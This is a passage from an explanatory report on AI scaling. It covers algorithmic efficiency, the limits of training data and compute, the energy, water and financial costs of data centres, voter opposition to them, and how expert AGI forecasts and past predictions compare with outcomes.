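Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If all the models lay on one smooth curve, size would explain the fall. If the newer models lay well below the older ones' curve, the explanation would be methods. Without that plot, even how large the improvement is remains hard to judge, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor, on OpenAI's code. In Hoffmann's fit, a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the loss above the floor. If code behaves the same way and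 the floor is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about a hundred times the compute. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall would take only six or seven times the compute.

Anthropic's Kaplan says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, many of them much less. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, a model from 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$, so most of these Claude models used less than five times its training compute, yet they easily outperform it. A few of the Claude models may have taken much more compute, and Anthropic may have used larger models to help train smaller ones, but better methods must still account for a large part of the improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026, Chapter 1* (2026) adds that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, although the leading companies have stopped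 reporting theirs.

Economists of technology would call this a gain in efficiency, and researchers have tried to measure it. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected results from more than 200 language models released between 2012 and 2023 for *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over four years that makes a wide range:

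| Halving time | Less compute needed after one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 780 times |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines which inventions produced these gains. Ho's figures imply that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed the main inventions one at a time from small models and found that together they accounted for less than a factor of ten. Adding estimates from other papers brought the total to under 100. Most of the rest came from replacing an older network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage is modest in small models and grows with compute.

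That finding suggests that compute and ideas partly depend on each other. The most valuable idea of the period would have seemed unimpressive to anyone who tested it only with a little compute, and extra compute would have achieved far less without it. The finding also gives less reason to hope that better algorithms can sustain progress once compute stops growing, since some of their benefit comes from that growth.

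### How much text is left

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022, revised in 2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of how much text is available for training. They counted only text on the public web that was written by people and good enough for training, and allowed for using it several times. They estimated the supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected the largest training runs to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites the same years and warns that growth in capability may be approaching a "structural ceiling".

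The K2 Team used 15.1 trillion tokens, and in 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models, about an eighth of the central estimate of the supply. How long the rest lasts depends on how developers spend additional compute. If they increase model size and data equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, using eight times the data takes about 70 times the compute. With compute growing fourfold each year, they would reach that level in three years. But if they keep the model the same size and spend all the additional compute on longer training, using eight times the data takes only eight times the compute, and the supply runs out in about a year and a half. Developers have been moving toward longer training.

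On the other hand, the Claude figures suggest that many commercial models are growing by much less than fourfold a year. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations needs only 18 trillion tokens if it follows Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, but 167 trillion if the model has 100 billion active parameters.

Repetition stretches the supply, up to a point. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and fitted a formula for how much fresh data a repeated dataset is worth:

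$$D' = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-R/15.4}\right)\right]$$

$U$ is the amount of unique text and $R$ is the number of passes over it after the first. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique data, almost as good as new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times, and the value never exceeds 16.4 times, however many passes are made. Villalobos's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes a bonus for repetition, so it can't be multiplied by these values. Better training methods, like those of Kim, Kotha and colleagues, may raise the limit, though their experiments were small.

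The other way to get more text is to have models write it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained on earlier models' output, generation after generation, gradually forget rare cases and end up producing nonsense. A bell curve illustrates the cause. If you draw 100 points from one, fit a new curve to them, and keep repeating this with each new curve, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% each time because samples tend to miss the extremes. After 100 generations, on average only 37% of the original variance remains.

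Developers rarely train this way, because they keep the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding each generation's output to the real text, rather than replacing it, kept the error from growing without limit. Synthetic text can also speed up training. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). At the larger data budgets, models trained on one part rephrased web text to two parts ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Using only rephrased text was no faster than using only ordinary text.

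This fits the AI Index, which finds that synthetic data still does not replace real data in pretraining, and the K2 Team's corpus, where software wrote most of the text but started from plenty of human text. Rephrasing mainly helps a model get more out of facts already written down. In mathematics and programming, however, a proof checker or test suite can confirm that a generated solution is right, so developers can use compute to produce new and reliable data. AlphaProof's 100 million generated proofs are the clearest case. The supply of text is therefore a much tighter limit in subjects where a model's work can't be checked automatically.

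### Electricity and chips until 2030

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI asked in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) how large a single training run could become by the end of the decade. They estimated four limits separately:

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | $2 \times 10^{29}$ | 10,000 times |
| Production of chips | $9 \times 10^{29}$ | 50,000 times |
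| Data, including images and video | $2 \times 10^{30}$ | 80,000 times |
| Latency | $3 \times 10^{31}$ | 1,000,000 times |

Latency is a limit because a network's layers have to run one after another, and each training step has to finish before the next begins. Adding chips doesn't shorten that sequence. All four estimates are very uncertain, and the one for data spans more than a factor of 1,000. The data estimate is also much higher than the estimate for text alone, because it assumes that a model can learn as much from a suitable quantity of video as from writing.

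Power is the tightest limit in the table, yet it leaves room for an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Sevilla's group put the historical growth in training compute at four times a year, and the largest runs kept up that rate for a while. Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, almost exactly what growth of four times a year from GPT-4 would produce. Reaching $2 \times 10^{29}$ by mid-2030 requires growth of about 3.3 times a year from Grok 4.

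It is less clear whether developers will want runs that large. On the same trend, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about $2 \times 10^{27}$ operations, but most of the year's Claude models used less than about a twentieth of that. The AI Index reports that training compute has continued to rise, but the leading companies no longer disclose enough to determine how fast. For most of its products, Anthropic evidently found better uses for compute than one enormous training run.

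So the AI100 panel's claim about data has some support, at least for text. Its claim about compute can only be an economic one, because the physical limits are several years away. Developers would stop sooner if they found that the next tenfold increase in compute brought too little benefit to justify its price.

### Ord on what RL and inference buy

Ord thinks this is already happening with the two kinds of scaling that took over from pretraining. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) he compared charts that OpenAI had published for o1 on a mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took the model's accuracy from about 20% to 80%. RL needed twice as many factors of ten for the same improvement, so about 10,000 times as much compute. Earlier estimates suggested that a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. Ord put the two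 together:

| To match 100 times more pretraining | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| Inference compute | 1,000 times |
| RL compute | 1,000,000 times |

RL could still produce large gains in 2024 and 2025 because developers started with so little of it. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, scaling it up another tenfold makes the whole training run more than five times as expensive. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that RL catching up with pretraining would move the trend in METR's time horizons forward by less than a year, after which the older, slower trend would resume.

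Ord attributes RL's inefficiency to how little information it provides. A verifier that reports only success or failure gives at most one bit for a whole attempt, and if the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. An attempt may be 50,000 tokens long. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, and at Chinchilla's loss 50,000 tokens contain about 140,000 bits. Ord concludes that RL yields between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of computing as pretraining does.

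But the bits are not equally useful, because most of the 140,000 concern wording, while the verifier's single bit records whether the program works, which is what the user cares about. A pretrained model may also need only a little more training to use what it already knows. Kaplan's figures show how much this can help: o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, while the much larger GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher.

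The arithmetic's weak point is that it relies on a few charts from one company about one contest, on which scores can't exceed 100%. Better RL methods would also change how much compute a given improvement takes, just as better pretraining methods changed Hoffmann's constants. Ord's qualitative claim is more likely to hold than his factor of a million. Anyone who extrapolates from 2024 and 2025 has to explain what will replace the rapid growth of RL in those years.

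Another drawback of inference is that a developer pays for it every time somebody uses the model, but pays for training only once. Ord has argued that the cost of running agents is also rising exponentially, and that some models now cost almost as much per hour as a person. If agents handle longer tasks mainly because users pay for more computation, METR's horizons overstate the progress.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees. In reply, a reader proposed checking this by comparing how fast the time horizon doubles with how fast the inference cost of a task at that horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles every four months and the cost every eight, then after eight months an agent does tasks four times as long for twice the money, so work that would take a human an hour costs half as much. If the rates are reversed, it costs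 twice as much.

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. That is compatible with Ord's complaint, since the newest abilities can be very expensive at first and become cheap within a year or two. Falling prices help a company that needs only last year's abilities, but one that always needs the best agent may still pay more every year.

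## What scaling costs in energy, water and money

The price a company pays for its agents covers only part of their cost. Data centres draw on power grids and rivers that other people also use, and investors are paying for much of the equipment long before customers do.

### How much electricity AI uses

According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or bill ­ion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency projects 950 TWh for 2030, which would raise data centres' share of the world's electricity from 1.5% to about 3%. A year earlier, in *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, it had projected about 945 TWh, so the forecast hardly changed despite a year of record investment. Shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory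 chips limit how quickly that investment can produce working data centres.

These totals are all estimates because companies disclose too little about their consumption. A United Nations University institute puts the 2025 figure at 448 TWh, according to The Maritime Executive's *UN Details Escalating Water, Land, and CO2 Emission Consequences* (2026).

AI's share is even less certain. The IEA expects the consumption of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, while *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) projects 40% growth for conventional ones. Together with the totals for all data centres, these growth rates imply that AI-focused data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 35% of the total, and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, just over half. The UN institute attributes only about 20% of the 2025 total to AI, or 90 TWh. It counts AI workloads rather than buildings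 designed for AI, which may explain part of the gap. Neither estimate separates LLMs from other AI, such as social media recommendation systems.

The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, still only about 2% of the electricity sector's total. The UN institute estimates they could reach 400 million tonnes by 2030, depending on how utilities generate the power. The AI Index estimates emissions from single training runs but has no measurements. According to the Greek newspaper To Pontiki, it puts xAI's Grok 4 at 72,816 tonnes, 14 times its figure for GPT-4. That is about as much as 1,160 cars emit over their lifetimes.

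Estimates of water use differ mostly because of what they include. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, nearly all for cooling. The UN institute's estimate of 9.3 trillion litres for data centres includes the water used to generate their electricity. If that estimate corresponds to the institute's projection of electricity use in 2030, it comes to about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour.

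The AI Index estimates that answering queries with GPT-4o takes up to 1.6 billion litres of water a year. At two litres a day each, that would meet the drinking needs of about 2.2 million people. The widely repeated claim that it exceeds the needs of 12 million, which appears in the headline of beppegrillo.it's *L'IA beve come 12 milioni di persone*, is wrong, because it would give each of them only a third of a litre a day. A worldwide total is also a poor guide to harm, since the same withdrawal can strain an aquifer in a desert and make no difference beside a large river. Air cooling saves water in dry places but usually takes more electricity.

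### A prompt, a training run and an agent

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurement by a developer. They metered the machines behind Google's Gemini app and divided the energy used by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and other processors, memory, idle machines and cooling used the rest. If they had counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, the figure would have been 0.10 Wh.

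To get this median, Google averaged the energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. A small share of very long requests can therefore use a lot of energy without changing the result. Google's emissions figure of 0.03 grams per prompt takes into account the clean power the company buys. Based on the average mix on the grids that supply its data centres, the figure would be about 0.09 grams, and neither number includes training.

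Energy figures for agents are rougher. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated how much electricity his own use of Claude Code consumed. Over eight weeks, his 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. Anthropic publishes no energy figures, so he converted tokens to electricity using three published methods and got about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. His median session used about 600 Wh. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) had estimated 41 Wh for a median session with far fewer tokens.

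In July 2025 OpenAI told Axios that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. Combining that number with Google's energy per prompt gives a rough sense of scale:

| Activity | Electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One chat prompt | 0.24 Wh | Developer's measurement |
| 2.5 billion chat prompts | 600 MWh | Calculated |
| Training GPT-5 | 100,000 MWh | UN institute's estimate |
| One coding session, Couch | 41 Wh | Estimated from tokens |
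| One coding session, Hausfather | 600 Wh | Estimated from tokens |
| A million sessions like Hausfather's | 600 MWh | Calculated |

On these figures, ChatGPT's users would take five and a half months to use as much electricity as the training run. A million heavy coding sessions would use as much as all users' chat prompts do in a day.

A year of those chat prompts uses about 0.2 TWh, roughly a thousandth of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. So the reassuring figures about chatbots are probably right, but they cover almost none of the total. The rest goes to training, experiments, video, agents and AI other than LLMs, and outsiders don't know how much each uses.

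Researchers have only begun to measure agents' energy use directly. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the power drawn by a whole machine while a small open model worked on 50 software repairs. The machine drew 1,406 watts on average, and an estimate based only on its graphics chips would have missed the 44% used by other components.

### The 20-watt brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which comes to 3,500 kWh over 20 years. The estimated energy for training GPT-5 would run more than 28,000 brains from birth to the age of 20. The brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible on very little power, so somebody might find a much more efficient design than an LLM. But it doesn't follow that an inefficient design can't become intelligent.

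The comparison with the brain is a misleading measure of energy use, because millions of people can use a model after one training run, whereas each person has to be educated separately. A chat prompt uses 0.24 Wh, which would run a brain for 43 seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to write an equally good answer, their brain uses more energy than the chatbot.

Agents compare less well, but the result depends on whether one counts the energy used by a person's brain or whole body. Suppose a 600 Wh coding session replaces eight hours of a programmer's work. The programmer's brain would use 160 Wh in that time, and the whole body, at about 100 watts, would use 800 Wh. In either case, the agent's electricity adds to total energy use, because the programmer's body keeps using energy whether or not the agent does the job.

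### Efficiency, clean power and savings elsewhere

The IEA reports that energy use per task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Elsworth and colleagues report a 33-fold drop for the median Gemini prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. Better models reduced energy use by a factor of 23, and fuller use of the machines reduced it by a further factor of 1.4. Prices per token have also fallen steeply.

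Cleaner electricity would cut emissions without any change to the models. Hausfather calculates that largely clean power would reduce the emissions from his own AI use by about 90%. Technology companies buy more renewable power under long-term contracts than any other corporate sector, and they are helping to finance nuclear plants and batteries.

But they are also in a hurry to get power. American developers have planned or proposed 47 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at data-centre sites, though only about a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* suggests developers are hurrying because a data centre's returns depend more on how soon it gets power than on what the power costs.

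AI might also save energy in the rest of the economy. The IEA thinks well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what it expects data centres to consume in 2030. This assumes that companies overcome obstacles such as a lack of digital skills. Much of the saving would come from software that runs factories and power grids, which doesn't have to include an LLM. The agency estimates that economic growth from AI would raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. That could cancel the savings, which equal about 3% of final energy consumption.

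There is little evidence that chatbots cut emissions. According to beppegrillo.it, a weak source, environmental groups reviewed more than 150 climate claims about AI and found that only 26% cited published research. They found no case in which a consumer chatbot had verifiably cut emissions.

### Why efficiency has not reduced the total

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Skeptical Science applies the same argument to AI, saying that if better chips were going to reduce its energy use, they would have already.

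The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If energy per task also fell tenfold, they did about 15 times as much work. Not all of that growth is a rebound from lower costs, since the major providers' active users tripled and some of the new users would have come anyway. Without the efficiency gains, the same work would have taken ten times the electricity, but much of it would not have been worth doing.

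The saving is also smaller than the fall in price per token implies, because agents use so many more tokens. Hausfather's prompts used an average of 2.9 million tokens each, while a simple chat exchange uses about a thousand. About 96% of his tokens were text that the agent was re-reading. Even if re-reading costs only a tenth as much as reading fresh text, one of his prompts costs nearly 400 times as much as a chat exchange at the same price per token. The agent does much more for the money, though, so the two are different products.

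*Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) avoids that problem by keeping the tasks the same. Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely, here in 4 bits each, and it generally reduced the energy per token. But the compressed models sometimes needed so many extra tokens that a completed task took up to 3.5 times as much energy. For example, if compression saves 40% per token but the agent needs twice as many tokens, the task uses 20% more energy. The effect varied with the task and the model. This is good evidence that extra tokens can cancel out the savings per token, but the study covers only one technique on local machines, so it can't show how fast the cost of a finished task is falling across the industry.

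The price of electricity gives users little reason to use less of it. Willison (2026) reports that Couch's typical day with coding agents used as much energy as 4,400 ordinary queries and cost $15 to $20 in tokens. At 0.3 Wh per query, that is 1.3 kWh. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would make up less than 1% of what he spends on tokens, so even a large carbon tax would barely change what he pays.

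### Is AI paying its way?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count compiled after their first-quarter results. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the benefits don't show up in economic statistics or companies' returns. The panel also says in its summary, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, that the investment is fuelling fears of a financial bubble.

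Against this stands some of the fastest revenue growth of any industry. Most of the figures are much less solid than a company's audited accounts:

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | over $20 billion | Its finance chief, unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, September 2026 | near $70 billion | Unnamed sources, reported by Axios |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue, July 2026 | over $65 billion | One unnamed source, reported by Reuters |
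| Cash OpenAI expected to burn through 2029 | about $115 billion | Company projection, reported by The Information in September 2025 |

Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it overstates what a growing company has earned. OpenAI projected its cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, before most of the growth in the table, so the true figure may be much higher or lower.

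The investment makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. If the equipment lasts five years, $725 billion of spending works out to $145 billion a year, before electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $135 billion. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall because buildings last longer than five years and much of the equipment serves advertising and ordinary cloud customers. But it also counts only one year's spending and treats all of the two developers' revenue as available to pay suppliers, which makes the shortfall look smaller.

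AI can also be useful without repaying investors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Most of the tools they use are free or nearly free.

The financial and environmental worries partly depend on opposite outcomes. In *AI Electricity use*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), argues that AI currently uses little electricity but that the growth needed to justify AI companies' valuations is "staggering". Such growth may reward investors while straining power grids. Without it, investors would lose money and much of the expected electricity demand would never appear, though the bust could still leave behind gas turbines that nobody would otherwise have built.

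### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states chose new limits or requirements for data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count slightly different sets of measures, and Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites Ballotpedia's tally of 46 out of 47 for the year.

Few of these measures were outright bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found at least six. Many others cap a site's power, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons (about 380,000 litres) of water a day. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

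Electricity bills, water and noise were common complaints about data centres. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an organizer in Florida who heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door. The organizer also objects that developers choose mostly Black communities. In an NBC exit poll reported in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress.

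The industry's defenders reply that electricity use is not a harm in itself. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them* argues that data centres are not among the top three drivers of rising electricity demand worldwide, and that governments should act on actual harms such as higher bills or pollution. That is reasonable as global policy, but it doesn't help a town whose utility has to build a power station for one customer. The IEA finds that new demand can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity and raise them where it doesn't.

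So far the opposition has barely slowed construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval. A wider rule would have more effect. Campaigners in Ohio want the 2027 ballot to include a constitutional amendment prohibiting data centres above 25 megawatts, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Most traditional data centres would fall under that limit, but the largest AI sites use over 100 megawatts.

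### Would another kind of AI cost less?

None of these measures is specific to LLMs. If LeCun's or Friston's approach produced a generally capable system, companies would build data centres for it too. A design that needed a hundredth of the energy per task would use as much in total once people gave it a hundred times as many tasks. AXIOM needs little compute, but it does none of the work that customers pay LLMs to do, so it doesn't show whether a generally capable alternative would use fewer resources.

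LLM agents use some of their energy re-reading their context, which they have to do because their weights stay fixed. Re-read tokens made up 96 of every 100 in Hausfather's records. At a tenth of the energy of fresh text, those 96 took about as much energy as ten fresh tokens, probably more than the agent used on the other four. A system that stored new experience in its weights, as Sutton wants, could avoid much of this re-reading, though the extra training would also use energy.

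The environmental case would favour another kind of AI over LLMs only if someone showed that a different system could do the same work to the same standard with less electricity, counting its failed attempts. Nobody has done so for the range of work that LLMs now do. Until someone does, the energy and water figures are a better argument for controlling where companies build data centres and how they power them than for choosing one AI design over another.

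## Expert forecasts, past predictions and the tests that would tell the views apart

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey that critics of scaling often use to claim that three quarters of AI researchers agree with them. The survey question was broader than most people who quote the figure suggest.

### What 76% of respondents doubted

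AAAI invited its whole community to take part, and 475 people did. Of these, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About a fifth were students. According to the published result, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. That sentence gives no date or threshold for AGI.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew a share in that range, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who chose to answer them.

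Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", and The Decoder ran the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. That inference is sound, because anyone who doubts all current approaches must doubt LLMs too. But the survey doesn't favour LeCun's alternative, JEPAs, since a researcher who considers them equally hopeless would have given the same answer. The question was also about "scaling up", so somebody who expects LLMs to reach AGI after one more big idea could answer "unlikely", as could Altman, judging by his remark in Cambridge.

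Another result is closer to Marcus's position. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. It isn't obvious how to calculate the symbolic share for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which writes its own rules as text.

### What the forecasting panel expects

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a more exact question to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely most of its panel was to agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

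The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming it does, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80%, to account for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall odds therefore become even only in the late 2050s, not in 2050. These dates are compatible with the AAAI result, since AGI in 2050 could come from methods nobody has invented yet.

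The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, criticized one of the institute's questions for mixing beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. The AGI question also mixes the two. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 should answer 2045 if they think their colleagues will take ten years to admit it has arrived. The institute changed the wording in its document but maintained that the problem didn't affect its major findings.

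The panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a comment on the post, the set contained only 15 problems, so the model solved five problems, while the median forecast implied about two. In April 2026 the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

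The same pattern appeared earlier, in a 2022 tournament. Experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models later reached on three benchmarks, and superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. All three benchmarks reflect progress in language models, so the results are closer to one surprise than to three independent ones.

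Mathematics may provide a bigger surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. If Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands, AI reached that milestone about 14 years before the deadline. Most of the experts probably had later dates in mind, but the early result wouldn't make the 60% forecast wrong.

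The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined predictions in Sage's survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. A writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. These results fit poorly with the complaint that benchmarks improve while customers see little benefit. Even a consistent bias in benchmark forecasts would be weak evidence about AGI as the institute defines it, because a single occupation that AI can't do is enough to delay it.

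### Predictions that came due

Most respondents to the questions in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* wanted the community to keep a list of predictions and check them regularly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does this for what it calls the loudest predictions. By September it had settled five of its 11 predictions, scoring four as missed. The one that came true was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table includes the four misses, along with predictions by critics of scaling.

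| Prediction | Made | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years | 2016 | Missed |
| LeCun: no model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | January 2022 | Wrong; chatbots could answer this by 2023 |
| Marcus: deep learning may be approaching diminishing returns | March 2022 | Too vague to score, but GPT-4 was a large advance a year later |
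| Marcus: AI won't manage three of five difficult tasks by 2029 | May 2022 | Open |
| Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 | March 2024 | Missed |
| Marcus: no massive advance and no robust cure for hallucination in 2024 | March 2024 | Right about hallucination; o1 makes the rest debatable |
| Amodei: powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | October 2024 | Not yet, but "could" rules nothing out |
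| Marcus: AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | Open |
| Altman: agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| LeCun: within five years, nobody sensible will use LLMs as the central part of an AI system | January 2025 | Open |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | March 2025 | Missed |

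LeCun's prediction about the table failed because he said "never". He gave the example in a popular podcast, whose transcript could then enter later models' training data, so a fair test would use other objects. He can still argue that a model that correctly describes the motion in words couldn't guide a robot's hand.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus, Marcus cited errors on unusual inputs, such as a system that mistook an apple for an iPod because of a paper label. These errors showed that the systems were unreliable, but not that they would soon stop improving. A year after the article, OpenAI's pretraining loss stalled for almost three years. Because Marcus gave no dates, his supporters can cite the stall, while his opponents can cite what reasoning models achieved during it.

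Marcus's bets are much more precise. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet on five tasks, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, following the plot of a film, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Musk didn't take it up. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepted a bet for 2027, which he wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair to him. Three of the ten tasks are work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so AI has to manage at least one of those three to reach eight.

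Whenever company leaders were wrong, they had predicted too much too soon. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that they were the only group that had tended to be too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and only slightly, while superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. He suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd and the Ledger can both be right, because the most prominent predictions are usually extreme.

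Detailed scenarios are easier to score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. They raised the estimate to 75% in July on preliminary data. They were grading their own work, but their admission that progress was slower than they had predicted is more credible than a claim of success would be.

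Some verdicts on past forecasts only compare them with other forecasts. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computation training an AGI would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would be able to afford it. Her central dates fell in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* praises her assumptions about compute but calls the conclusion twenty years too late. Nobody can know that yet, because AGI hasn't arrived, and the 2026 panel's median of 2050 is close to her dates.

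### Six tests

Marcus's bets are about AI of any kind. If a robot using one of LeCun's world models cooked dinner in a stranger's kitchen, that would count against Marcus but wouldn't show that scaling LLMs works. The following tests would better distinguish the views.

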